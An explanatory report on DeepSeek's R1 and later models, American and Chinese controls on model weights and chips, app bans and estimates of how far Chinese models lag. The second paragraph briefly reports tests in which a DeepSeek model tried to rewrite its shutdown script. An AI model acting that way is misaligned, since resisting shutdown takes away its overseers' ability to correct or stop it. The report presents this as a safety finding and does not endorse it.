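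Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese developers Tencent and Moonshot have since reduced the offensive cyber abilities of new models before releasing them, while Alibaba kept the weights of its latest flagship Qwen model private. Restoring a missing ability is harder than removing a refusal, because a user would need suitable data and computing power to train the skill back into the model. The disadvantage is that security staff use many of the same skills to find and repair faults.

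DeepSeek has also begun to treat hosting a model and releasing its weights as separate risks. In November 2026, the safety organisation Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). About a week later, DeepSeek published a policy that requires a separate approval for each, so it may offer a model through its app and API without approving the weights for download.

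## What governments did, and which measures reached the weights

DeepSeek adopted its new policy on releases voluntarily. Governments have also tried to decide who may use powerful models, through rules on weights, bans on apps and orders to American developers. Timing matters most, and few of the measures of 2025 and 2026 applied before a developer published its weights.

### The American control on model weights

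The United States published its first export control on model weights five days before R1's release. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), better known as the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in the Federal Register on 15 January 2025. It also extended chip licensing worldwide.

The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations whose developers had kept the weights private. A company needed a licence to send such weights abroad. The Bureau would normally grant one for 18 allies and partners, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, and refuse one for the rest of the world. Foreign customers could still use these models through an app or API.

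The Bureau chose training compute as a rough measure of a model's ability. It set the threshold at 10^26 operations because models below that level were already stored around the world and foreign developers offered similar ones, so controlling them would achieve nothing. It also expected foreign developers to keep producing stronger models, so it limited the rule to the most advanced ones.

Open-weight models were exempt for two reasons. First, the Bureau judged that their benefits outweighed their risks at the time, since small companies and safety researchers could use them without negotiating with a large developer. Second, it believed that the best open-weight models were weaker than the best private ones. Their developers had used less computing power and lacked the private methods that let leading companies get better results from the same computing power. R1 weakened the second reason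 within a week, because DeepSeek published a method that brought a model close to o1's performance with a modestly sized training run.

The Bureau also tied the control to the best open-weight model. It reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a private model weaker than one they could download. In the legal text, this became a threshold that could rise:

licence threshold = the larger of 10^26 and N

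N is the number of operations a developer would need to match the best open-weight model, using the most efficient published methods. If a company released an open-weight model that would take 3 × 10^26 operations to match, a private model trained with 2 × 10^26 would no longer need a licence. A large enough open release, even from China, would therefore have loosened the American control.

R1 took only about 3.3 × 10^24 operations to train, far too few to change the threshold, which stayed at 10^26. But R1 does reveal a flaw in the formula. A company that used 1.5 × 10^26 operations inefficiently might end up with a private model no better than R1. It would need a licence to export that model, even though anyone could download R1. The Bureau's explanation of the rule suggested that such a model should be exempt, but the legal text did not exempt it.

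The Bureau also claimed authority over some foreign models. According to the text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) from AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, the control covered weights from data centres outside the US that used controlled chips. A Chinese company that trained a large private model on Nvidia chips would in theory have needed an American licence to send the weights from China to Brazil. It could have avoided this by publishing the weights, which would have spread them much further than a sale to one customer.

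### Withdrawal, and a new limit on rented computing

Companies never had to comply with the rule, because the Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, that it would withdraw it. The administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security called this a rescission in its press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), but it left the text in the regulations and only stopped enforcing it. An article in the National Law Review, a legal news site, pointed out in July 2026 that the Bureau could have revived the control on weights without writing a new rule.

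The Bureau finally moved to repeal the rule in mid-November 2026, as part of new restrictions on rented computing. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the restrictions were due to take effect on publication, scheduled for 19 November. The main provisions it lists concern chips and computing, and none replaces the control on weights.

WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that, before these restrictions, the Bureau's guidance had left rented computing outside the export rules. Under the new rule, a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if it uses covered chips to give a company headquartered in China more than 12 million points of processing power. The total is the sum of the chips' individual scores under the chip rules.

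An H800 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 such chips. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 of them and used 512 for the reasoning stage that turned V3's base network into R1. If DeepSeek had rented its chips abroad under the 2026 rule, the data centre would have needed a licence for V3 but not for the reasoning stage. A Chinese company that downloads a strong base model could therefore repeat R1's reasoning training on rented chips and stay below the limit. The rule makes it harder to train a new base model, but fewer companies need to train one when they can download open weights.

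The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the Bureau had asked Congress for a law on remote access, apparently because it believed it lacked the authority to regulate the service by itself.

In January 2026, the Commerce Department also tried to control model weights through chip exports. It began case-by-case reviews of exports to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's H200, with nine conditions. According to the National Law Review, cloud companies receiving the chips had to commit not to transfer model weights trained on them. This condition applies before publication, but it binds the cloud company, and it is unclear whether it would stop a customer from publishing a model the customer had trained on those chips.

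### Bans on DeepSeek's app

Outside the US, most governments that acted against DeepSeek in 2025 were worried about its app and website, which sent users' data to China. Their measures had different legal grounds:

| Place | Date in 2025 | Measure | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 30 January | The data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data | EU data protection law |
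| Taiwan | 31 January | The digital ministry told government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure not to use DeepSeek | information security |
| Australia | 4 February | The Home Affairs department ordered federal agencies to remove DeepSeek's apps and web services | government security rules |
| South Korea | 15 February | DeepSeek suspended new downloads of its app on the privacy regulator's recommendation | privacy law |
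| Germany | 27 June | Berlin's data protection commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content | EU rules on sending data abroad and on online platforms |

The South Korean suspension lasted until 28 April, when DeepSeek put the app back in the stores. People who had already installed the app could use it throughout the suspension. In Italy, DeepSeek had told the regulator that it did not operate there and that EU law did not apply to it. The German commissioner had first asked DeepSeek to withdraw the app or meet the EU's requirements for sending data to China. When it did neither, she reported the app to the two companies that run the app stores, because they do business in Germany and have to respond to such reports.

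These measures did little to restrict access to R1's weights. A company in Milan or Seoul that ran the model on its own server, or paid Microsoft to run it, would send no data to DeepSeek, which would remove the regulators' main objection. The privacy regulators wanted to protect personal data, not to keep people away from a capable model, so it would be unfair to call the measures a failure for this reason. But they would have done little to stop someone looking for a model with weak safeguards.

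American efforts to keep DeepSeek's app off government devices had a similarly narrow purpose. Texas banned it from state devices on 31 January 2025. A week later, Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Darin LaHood proposed a law to ban it from federal devices. A government can enforce such a ban fairly easily because it owns the devices.

Senator Josh Hawley's bill, introduced on 29 January, went much further. It would have banned imports of AI technology developed in China, with prison sentences of up to 20 years, and its wording was broad enough to cover downloading R1. Such a law could have forced Microsoft and Amazon to drop the model, but it would have been much harder to enforce against individuals, because a downloaded copy works without an internet connection and looks like any other large file. It also would not have applied to users outside the US.

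### Switching off an American model

The US government had much more control over a model that stayed on an American company's servers. On 12 June 2026, days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department told the company it needed export licences before making them available to any foreign person. Anthropic had to suspend access. A second letter on 26 June exempted "certain trusted partners". Fable 5 returned on 1 July with additional safeguards, but Mythos 5 was still available only to approved American institutions that month.

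According to the National Law Review, the department never published the letters. The letters reportedly relied on the main export control statute and on rules about military and intelligence users. Without the text, outsiders cannot judge whether the legal basis was sound or know exactly what Anthropic had to do.

The letters also reversed the approach of the AI Diffusion Rule, under which the Bureau had restricted transfers of private weights in 2025 but left foreigners free to use the models through an API. In 2026, the department restricted API use even though the weights had not been transferred. The order could work within days because Anthropic held the only authorised copies and could shut off the service.

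No government could have suspended access to R1 in this way, and foreign users who lost Fable 5 could turn to a similarly open model. In mid-June, during the suspension, the Chinese developer Z.ai released GLM-5.2 with open weights under the same MIT licence as R1. CAISI later judged it comparable overall to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was about six months older. The letters therefore denied foreign users the best American models, but those users could still download a capable but somewhat weaker model.

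Such orders may also push customers towards open-weight models. At the G7 summit in June, French president Emmanuel Macron warned that if the US could cut off access overnight, it would hurt American AI companies as well as the economies that depended on them. Chinese models were already popular because they were cheap, so their share of traffic does not show whether anyone switched because of the letters.

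### China's proposal to license model weights

Unlike the American controls, a Chinese control could restrict the release of model weights, because it could apply to a Chinese developer before it publishes them. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries issued Announcement 48, which proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the list of those that companies may not export freely. According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), an analysis by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, the proposal would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and require licences for the other 17.

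For large models, the licence requirement would cover the weights and the main intermediate versions saved during training, known as checkpoints. It would also cover the source code, the architecture, and methods for training the model and running it faster. A model would come under the requirement if it met any one of three tests:

- it took at least 10^26 operations to train;
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters;
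- it ranks among the world's top ten in public evaluations at the time of export.

The first threshold is the same as in the AI Diffusion Rule. ChinaTalk (2026), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, reports that no released Chinese model was thought to have reached it by 20 October 2026. The largest had used about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of the threshold. So 21 months after the American rule was written, it would probably not have covered any of these models even if their developers had kept the weights private.

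The parameter test is better suited to Chinese models because many of them, like R1, are mixtures of experts, which take little training compute for their size. ChinaTalk counts four Chinese models above 2 trillion parameters, including Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max. No DeepSeek model has reached that size. A developer could avoid the test by making its next model slightly smaller, but Alibaba would have to give up its plans, announced in September, for models with 5 to 10 trillion parameters.

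The ranking test is the vaguest. It covers overall performance, specialised skills, volume of use, safety, training efficiency "or others", and the draft does not name the organisations whose rankings count. Rankings often differ, and a cheap, popular model could make the top ten for volume of use without being among the most capable. The ministry would therefore have considerable freedom to decide which models the test covers.

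It is also not entirely clear how these tests relate to the draft's rules on training data. The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) says that the size and ranking tests apply to models trained on "important data", a category of information that could harm national security or public safety if it leaked. Jincheng Tongda & Neal and the National Law Review (2026) instead treat training on important data as a separate reason to require a licence. Their reading would make the proposal much broader than the newspaper suggests. Under both readings, the draft would ban exports of models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese law.

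China's commerce ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse and keep AI under human control, and mentioned attacks on critical infrastructure and government systems. ChinaTalk thinks the controls on leading models and chip designs have more to do with protecting intellectual property. The list of covered items supports this view because it includes architecture and training methods, which are more useful to a competitor than to a hacker who only wants to run the model.

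### How the Chinese draft treats open releases

China has benefited greatly from open releases, and the draft makes several concessions to them. Technology that is already public would need no licence, so R1 and the other models Chinese companies have published would stay available. Foreign customers could also keep using Chinese models through apps, websites and APIs. Publishing the weights of a new model would come under the rules, but the ministry proposes to license open-source releases automatically.

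The ministry has not yet explained how automatic licensing would work or who would qualify. The National Law Review says that a first release is not "already public", so a developer would need to go through this procedure before uploading a new covered model. After the upload, the exemption for public technology would apply and the ministry's control would end.

One requirement took effect immediately. Since 16 October, exporters have had to register exports of the listed technologies with the commerce ministry in advance, along with any they had already begun but not finished. They have to notify the ministry but do not need its approval. The requirement applies when a company transfers ownership of the technology abroad, licenses it for use abroad or comes under foreign control, and the ministry can add other cases. Jincheng Tongda & Neal give model weights as an example of technology that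 is licensed. The registration form also has a space for exports made without a contract, which may refer to open-source releases, according to ChinaTalk.

Registration gives the ministry information about coming exports while it decides on the final rules. Until the list takes effect, developers have a reason to publish large models quickly, because weights that are already public by then will be exempt. Shivam (2026) points out in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that Indian companies building on DeepSeek's and Alibaba's models can keep the versions they have but do not know whether they will get the next ones.

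The comment period closed on 15 November. Jincheng Tongda & Neal's article, published two days later, still describes the list as a draft. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026), published on 20 November, calls the scope of both the proposed controls and the registration requirement "unsettled", although it also describes the comments as still to come.

### Both rules applied to R1

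R1 is a useful test case for the two rules because DeepSeek and outside testers have published most of the figures needed to apply them. The American control applied only if a model met all its conditions, whereas the Chinese draft requires a licence if a model meets any one of the three tests and is not already public.

| Rule | Condition | R1 on 20 January 2025 | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | at least 10^26 training operations | about 3.3 × 10^24 | no |
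| American | weights not published | published under the MIT licence | no |
| American | made in the US, or abroad with controlled chips | trained on H800s | yes |
| Chinese | at least 10^26 training operations | about 3.3 × 10^24 | no |
| Chinese | at least 2 trillion parameters | 671 billion | no |
| Chinese | world top ten at the time of export | joint first in one ranking four days later | unclear |
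| Chinese | not already public | first release | yes |

The American rule would not have covered R1 even if DeepSeek had kept the weights private, because training R1 took only about a thirtieth of the threshold compute. Reaching the threshold on DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have taken around four and a half years and cost about $160 million at $2 per chip hour. The Bureau expected models above the threshold to be dangerous and assumed that training compute was a good guide to ability, but R1 came close to o1 while far below the threshold.

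The rule also contained a provision against distillation, which might seem to apply to R1 if OpenAI's accusations are true. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data generated by one other model, the developer had to add the operations used to generate that data to the model's total. If the other model was private, the developer also had to add the operations used to train it. A small model trained mostly on o1's unpublished answers could therefore have come under the control because of the operations used to train o1.

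R1 would probably have stayed below the 10% limit. Turning V3's base network into R1 took 147,000 of the 2.94 million chip hours, or 5%. If operations were roughly proportional to chip hours, R1 would have stayed below the limit even if DeepSeek had spent all 147,000 hours training on unpublished answers from one OpenAI model. OpenAI's text on public web pages would not have counted, because it was already published. R1 could have exceeded the limit only if V3's main training had included a large amount of unpublished OpenAI output, and there is no public evidence that it did.

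Companies could also train R1 much further without the resulting model becoming controlled. Under the legal text, a model derived from published weights was uncontrolled unless its developer added more than 2.5 × 10^25 operations or 25% of the licence threshold, whichever was higher. Even the lowest possible limit, 2.5 × 10^25 operations, is more than seven times the compute DeepSeek used for V3. Perplexity's R1 1776 was far below that limit, so it would have been uncontrolled whether the company published it or kept it private.

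Under the Chinese draft, whether R1 was controlled would depend on its ranking. DeepSeek uploaded the weights on 20 January, before Chatbot Arena voters had compared R1 with other models, so it had no ranking there on the day of export. The ministry could look instead at DeepSeek's own results, which put R1 level with o1 in mathematics, but the draft refers to public evaluations by testing organisations and large platforms. When R1 tied for first place on Chatbot Arena on 24 January, its weights were already public and therefore exempt.

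This gap would matter less for a model that is first released as a hosted service. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised to publish the full weights by 27 July. In the days between, K3 reached the top of a major coding leaderboard. The ministry could have used that ranking, though K3 would have needed a licence anyway because it has more than 2 trillion parameters. When a developer publishes the weights on the first day, as DeepSeek did with R1, regulators have less information about the model before its weights are public.

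If the ministry had decided that R1 was in the top ten, DeepSeek could have needed an automatic licence for the January paper, separate from the one for the weights. The draft lists architecture and training methods among a covered model's core technologies, and the paper described R1's reinforcement learning in detail. The draft exempts academic publications only once they are public, while American rules exclude published research more generally. The ministry has not said whether it intends to apply its rules to scientific papers.

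The six distilled models would probably have fallen outside both rules. The largest has 70 billion parameters, and none needed close to 10^26 operations. The Chinese draft could have covered them only if they placed high in some specialised ranking. Developers abroad could also have made their own versions by collecting answers from R1's API, since the draft does not restrict this and DeepSeek's terms allowed it.

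The Chinese draft's main effect on a release like R1 would depend on the automatic licence. If the ministry grants it to every open-source developer that applies, a release might face little delay beyond paperwork. If the ministry can refuse an application or attach conditions, the Chinese government will be able to keep a Chinese model's weights from reaching the public, which the US government has never had the power to do with DeepSeek's.

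## What observers concluded about chip controls, and what later models show

China's draft rules would apply to models that developers have already trained, whereas the American chip controls were meant to limit what Chinese companies could train in the first place. After R1's release, observers disagreed about whether the controls had done so. Some concluded that they had failed, and others that they had backfired by making Chinese engineers more efficient. Defenders replied that the controls had come too late to affect R1, or that they limited the total amount of AI China could build and use, which can't be judged from a single model. These views lead to different predictions, and Chinese developers have since released enough models to test some of them.

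### The evidence of January 2025

On 27 January 2025, a week after R1's release, Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value, or about 17%. Dario Amodei called the fall "baffling" in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He runs Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, and had been calling for stricter chip controls before R1 appeared.

The fall in Nvidia's share price suggests that many investors suddenly expected the company to sell fewer chips, because developers would need fewer for each model. That was a guess about worldwide demand, so it is weak evidence of whether the US had kept chips from DeepSeek. There was also little new information that Monday, since DeepSeek had published V3's training cost a month earlier and the R1 paper the week before.

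Nvidia's shares had mostly recovered by March, according to CSIS. By then Microsoft, Google, Meta and Amazon had announced plans to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on chips and data centres in 2025, nearly 50% more than the year before. The price of renting H100s from Amazon had also risen, as customers tried out DeepSeek's models. CSIS explains this by Jevons' paradox, the idea that when a resource becomes more efficient to use, people may use so much more of it that total demand rises. The recovery suggests that investors again expected chips to be scarce and valuable, though it does not prove that the controls were working.

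DeepSeek's trouble serving its new users is more relevant. Lennart Heim, who researches computing power at the think tank RAND, said on a Just Security podcast that the pause in sign-ups for people without a Chinese phone number pointed to a shortage of chips. DeepSeek later reopened sign-ups, and CSIS thought this was probably because it had bought or rented more capacity. If so, the shortage was real, but DeepSeek eased it within weeks.

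Several defenders of the controls also quote Liang Wenfeng's remark that DeepSeek's problem was chip bans, not money. He said this in July 2024, before R1's release, and had no obvious reason to make American policy look effective.

Liang also said that Chinese companies needed up to four times as much computing power for the same results, which CSIS attributes to using H800s instead of H100s. A January 2025 essay by Heim and Huang, in *DeepSeek*, gives a longer version of the quotation. There, Liang multiplies a twofold gap in computing power by a twofold gap in data efficiency, because Chinese developers learned less from the same amount of data. Slower chips cannot explain the gap in data efficiency. The fourfold figure therefore at least partly reflects weaker training methods, and it is a poor measure of the controls' effect on DeepSeek.

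### Whether the controls failed

R1 offered a simple reason to think that chip controls had failed. Many Americans believed that the US had a decisive lead because its companies could afford huge numbers of Nvidia chips that China could not buy. According to CSIS's *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, R1 called that belief into question. Chinese state media went further, with one outlet announcing that "breaking through U.S. tech restrictions is not impossible". If this reading is right, Chinese developers should keep producing near-frontier models whatever the US does about chips.

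The main objection is that DeepSeek trained R1 on H800s, which the 2022 rule had failed to restrict. In RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025), Heim and Ashley Lin argued that a sound rule from the start would have forced DeepSeek to use H20s, which they say have 6.7 times less computing performance than H100s. V3's main training took a little under two months on 2,048 chips. If arithmetic speed were the only constraint, it would have taken about a year on the same number of H20s, or DeepSeek could have used about seven times as many to finish in the same time. A better rule would have made V3 slower and more expensive to train, but not impossible.

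Critics can reply that the effectiveness of controls depends on the officials who administer them. The Commerce Department took a year to correct the 2022 rule and was also slow to restrict high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Reports of a planned ban appeared in July 2024, but the ban only came in December. RAND thinks Chinese companies probably stockpiled enough memory in between to supply domestic chip production for a while. The H20 stayed on sale until April 2025, although by early February RAND and Amodei had both asked for a ban.

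The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek's Achievements and the Implications for Policy* (2025) likewise attributes DeepSeek's hardware to "gaps and lags" in the controls. The two sides therefore agree on most of the history but disagree about whether the government can learn to act faster. RAND hoped it could if the Bureau of Industry and Security hired people who understood chip hardware. A sceptic would expect Nvidia and its customers to keep adapting faster than the government.

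### Whether the controls backfired

Two days after Nvidia's shares fell, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up Chinese AI because "scarcity fosters innovation". Brookings argued that American companies could keep adding chips and so had little reason to use them carefully, while DeepSeek's engineers knew they could not succeed that way. It expected other Chinese companies to develop efficient methods too, and eventually to combine them with advanced chips made in China. It said its argument depended on DeepSeek's cost claims being accurate, and disclosed that Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were among its donors.

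The law professor Angela Zhang took a similar view in *DeepSeek Represents a Challenge to US Tech Oligopolies* (2025), writing that the restrictions "had the opposite effect" to the one intended. Internet Governance Project's *DeepSeek-OCR* (2025) made the same argument in October, after DeepSeek had released an unusually efficient model for processing documents. *DeepSeek-OCR* added that the Chinese company Tencent had trained its Hunyuan-Large model entirely on H20s.

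John Bansemer and Kyle Miller of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, claimed more cautiously that the shortage of computing power "likely catalysed some of these innovations". V3's design supports this claim, because DeepSeek worked hard to get around slow links between its chips. But the claim implies only that the controls changed what DeepSeek's engineers worked on. The controls backfired only if DeepSeek is further ahead than it would have been with all the chips it wanted.

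Opponents point out that AI was becoming more efficient anyway. RAND reports that over 12 years, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate of a factor of three. Amodei guessed four. On that trend, he expected a model as good as the leading American ones of a year earlier to cost three to four times less to train. He judged that V3's weaker performance accounted for another factor of two, so a training cost about eight times lower would have been normal.

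V3 cost $5.6 million, and eight times that is $45 million. Amodei says Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost "a few $10M's", so V3 was roughly on the trend. The factor of two is his own judgement, and he did not give Sonnet's exact cost. But the conclusion does not depend on his faster trend, because a factor of three a year gives $34 million, which is also a few tens of millions.

Innovations like DeepSeek's make up the trend, as Brookings could point out, but American companies with plenty of chips had been making them too. CSIS notes that High-Flyer was obsessed with computing efficiency before the controls existed. RAND adds that if a shortage of chips made developers more inventive, start-ups with very few chips would lead the field. The Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek’s Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025) accepts that DeepSeek had to search for ways to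 make the most of its hardware, but doubts that anyone would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of theirs to become more inventive.

Efficiency research may take a lot of hardware. Heim and Huang suggest that DeepSeek found its methods by trial and error on a large stock of chips, starting with the A100s High-Flyer bought before the controls. In that case, a company short of chips from the beginning might never have found those methods.

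Both sides of the debate over the controls need a comparison with a China free of them, which nobody can observe. Gregory Allen, who wrote CSIS's longer paper on DeepSeek, thinks that without them China might already have been ahead of the US. He says Chinese companies were spending nearly as much as American ones on data centres before the controls. He also points out that Nvidia could not make enough chips for all its customers, so every chip sold to China would have been one fewer for someone else, usually an American company. Just Security published a similar argument that DeepSeek could have gone much further with the computing resources of a leading American developer.

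These scenarios are no easier to test than Zhang's claim. After 2022, no large Chinese developer could lawfully buy the best chips for its data centres in China, so there is no unrestricted Chinese company to compare with DeepSeek. American developers had the chips, but they also differed from DeepSeek in money, staff and data. The best available evidence probably comes from Liang, who knew what his engineers could have done with more hardware and plainly wanted more.

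Even if scarcity did produce useful ideas, DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could apply them to much larger clusters. Heim and Huang distinguish an "access effect", which lets a smaller company reach an existing level of ability with fewer chips, from a "performance effect", which lets a company with many chips build something better. An efficient method has both effects, so it can help a smaller company reach that existing level while companies with more chips stay ahead.

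### Predictions about time and scale

Some observers thought the controls had taken effect late and that their impact might show over the next few years. Heim and Huang argued that real restrictions had begun only in October 2023, and that Chinese companies were still using data centres built before then. The controls would be tested when the companies had to replace or expand those data centres, and would matter a great deal if the next generation of models took 100,000 chips to train. Ball (2025), in *What DeepSeek r1 Means*, thought the gap could widen as American companies installed Nvidia's new Blackwell chips, and the Atlantic Council also said the effect might appear then.

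Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers could hide $1 billion in trade but could hardly hide $100 billion. In his view, the controls did not have to stop DeepSeek from getting tens of thousands of chips, as long as they stopped China from getting millions.

Predicting that a policy will work later is convenient for its supporters, because current evidence can never count against the prediction. Amodei at least gave dates by which his prediction can be tested, and part of that period has now passed.

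He also made a shorter-term prediction that has not held up well. He attributed R1 to a "crossover point", a short period in which several companies could build good reasoning models because the reinforcement learning stage was still cheap. He expected this period to end quickly as developers spent hundreds of millions of dollars on that stage. But Chinese companies have kept releasing reasoning models within months of the leading American companies.

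Ball and Heim also argued that the controls could be worthwhile even if Chinese models did not fall behind. Ball wrote that the controls were always unlikely to stop one company from reaching a particular score. He saw them as an attempt to deny China an "AI computing ecosystem", since the economic and military benefits come from serving a model to millions of people. According to Heim and Huang, AI companies typically use 60% to 80% of their computing power for work after training, including running models for users.

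Heim suggested in the podcast that, with limited chips, China might train one good model and offer it to 10 million people, while five competing companies served billions in the rest of the world. The Chinese model would also have less time to reason and could read fewer documents for each question. Comparing only the best model on each side would miss these differences. Heim expected good Chinese models to keep coming, so R1's successors do not count against his view the way they count against Amodei's crossover point.

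Part of Heim's example has turned out differently, though, because China has several competitive developers rather than one. In its V4 paper, DeepSeek describes V4 as level with Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1 on tests of agents.

Chip controls limit the scale of AI use mainly inside China, because foreign companies can host DeepSeek's open models on chips that China cannot buy. Heim and Huang acknowledged that their effect also depends on what the models are used for. Chip controls could obstruct mass surveillance, which takes a lot of computing power, but they have less effect on a single user.

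### DeepSeek's models after R1

DeepSeek published V2 in May 2024 and V3 seven months later. V4 took much longer, and CAISI was testing it in April 2026, 16 months after V3's release. In the meantime, DeepSeek mostly improved its existing models. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people, reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had delayed R1's successor after failing to train it on Huawei's Ascend chips, and had gone back to Nvidia chips for training.

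V3.2, released in December 2025, was V3.1 with further training and a method of handling long texts that needs less computation. An ordinary model compares each new token with every earlier one. V3.2 uses a small, fast component to score the earlier tokens, then compares the new one only with the 2,048 that score highest. In a text of 128,000 tokens, this reduces the main comparison by a factor of about 60, although the small component still has to score every earlier token. DeepSeek measured its published costs of running V3.2 on H800s, so at least part of its service was still using the older chips.

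*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) said that private models had been improving faster than open ones and that the gap "appears to be widening". It blamed this partly on open developers using too little computing power for training after the base model. For V3.2, DeepSeek spent more than 10% of the base model's training cost on this later training, compared with about 5% for R1. It also attributed V3.2's narrower knowledge to "fewer total training FLOPs" than leading private models had. These admissions are better evidence than a competitor's opinion, because DeepSeek had nothing to gain by making them.

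V4 was a larger effort. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two models, of which the larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters. It uses 49 billion of them for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 33 trillion tokens. The approximation used earlier for V3 gives:

6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion ≈ 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP

That is about three times V3's training compute. Epoch AI, again as cited by CSIS, estimates that the industry trend is growth of 4.6 times a year, or between seven and eight times over 16 months. The training compute of DeepSeek's base models therefore grew more slowly than the trend, as one would expect if the controls limit scale. The calculation leaves out the later stages of training, and DeepSeek may have had other reasons to keep the model small.

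It also shows how long an old stock of chips can remain useful. If DeepSeek had trained V4-Pro as efficiently as V3, the same 2,048 H800s could have trained it in about 160 days. A cluster of 10,000, the number SemiAnalysis believed DeepSeek had, could have done so in about a month. V4's size therefore doesn't prove that DeepSeek obtained newer chips. The test that Heim and Huang described, which comes when the old data centres are no longer enough, may not have happened yet.

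DeepSeek again found ways to save computing power. On a million-token text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the arithmetic per token that V3.2 would need and 10% of the memory for storing earlier tokens, so a server could hold about ten times as many very long conversations at once. Savings like these partly offset a shortage of chips, but American companies can copy them.

DeepSeek also kept reducing its reliance on fast links. Its software divides the experts into small groups, so a chip can compute with one group while data for the next arrives. For V4-Pro, DeepSeek calculated that each gigabyte per second of link speed can support 6.1 trillion operations per second. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second would need links of about 163 gigabytes per second, and faster links would add little. This is another reason to think the US was right to drop link speed from its chip test in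 2023.

The engineers tested this scheme on both Nvidia's chips and Huawei's Ascend chips, but published only the Nvidia version. The test shows that DeepSeek had prepared an important part of V4 to run on Chinese hardware, though not that it trained V4 on that hardware.

In early 2025, RAND judged Huawei's chips uncompetitive and falling further behind. The Ascend 910B was only 1.2 times as fast as the original 910, while leading companies were tripling performance between generations. Huawei's founder was more hopeful, telling Xi Jinping that February that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies that aimed for over 70% self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2028. If he succeeds, Brookings' prediction that China will eventually have both efficient methods and advanced chips will look much more plausible than it does now.

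### How far behind Chinese and open models are

Capability lag is the most direct test of these predictions, but the published figures differ by a factor of about two:

| What the estimate compares | Source | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| V3 with leading American models, January 2025 | Amodei | 7 to 10 months |
| V4-Pro with the best models, on reasoning tests | *DeepSeek-V4* | about 3 to 6 months |
| V4-Pro with the best public American models, in five fields | CAISI | about 8 months |
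| Open-weight models with the best models | Epoch AI | about 4 months |
| Models on cyber tasks only | Britain's AI Security Institute | 4 to 7 months |

CAISI published its estimate on 1 May 2026. It used a statistical method from school testing, in which the models are the students and the test problems are the exam questions. The method gives each model an ability θ and each problem a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is:

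p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI used the results of 35 models on 16 sets of problems to estimate each model's ability and each problem's difficulty, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. A model has a 50% chance of solving a problem whose difficulty equals its ability. On CAISI's scale, 200 extra points of ability triple the odds of solving a problem. V4-Pro scored 800, close to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was about eight months older. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so it would have about a 93% chance of solving a problem that V4-Pro solves half the time.

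The individual results show why another tester could reach a different answer:

| Test | GPT-5.5 (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | V4-Pro (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMaC 2024 (competition mathematics) | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 96 | 91 | 90 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 81 | 79 | 74 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles, not public) | 79 | 63 | 46 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language, not public) | 78 | 60 | 44 |
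| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking exercises) | 71 | 46 | 32 |

V4-Pro was level with GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics but 34 points behind on PortBench, a test that CAISI had written and not released. The best models all score close to 100% on older public tests, so those tests can no longer separate them. Developers can also train for a public test, on purpose or by accident. CAISI says DeepSeek's own choice of tests made V4 look about two months behind.

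CAISI has an interest in an American lead, but it took some precautions. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond to check it was running the model properly. The statistical error on V4-Pro's score is 28 points. American scores rose by roughly 460 points in the eight months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the error equals about half a month of progress, far less than the effect of the choice of tests.

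DeepSeek and CAISI also differed on when DeepSeek's models caught up with GPT-5. In December 2025, DeepSeek reported that V3.2 performed comparably to GPT-5, which was then four months old. CAISI did not find a DeepSeek model at that level until it tested V4 in April 2026.

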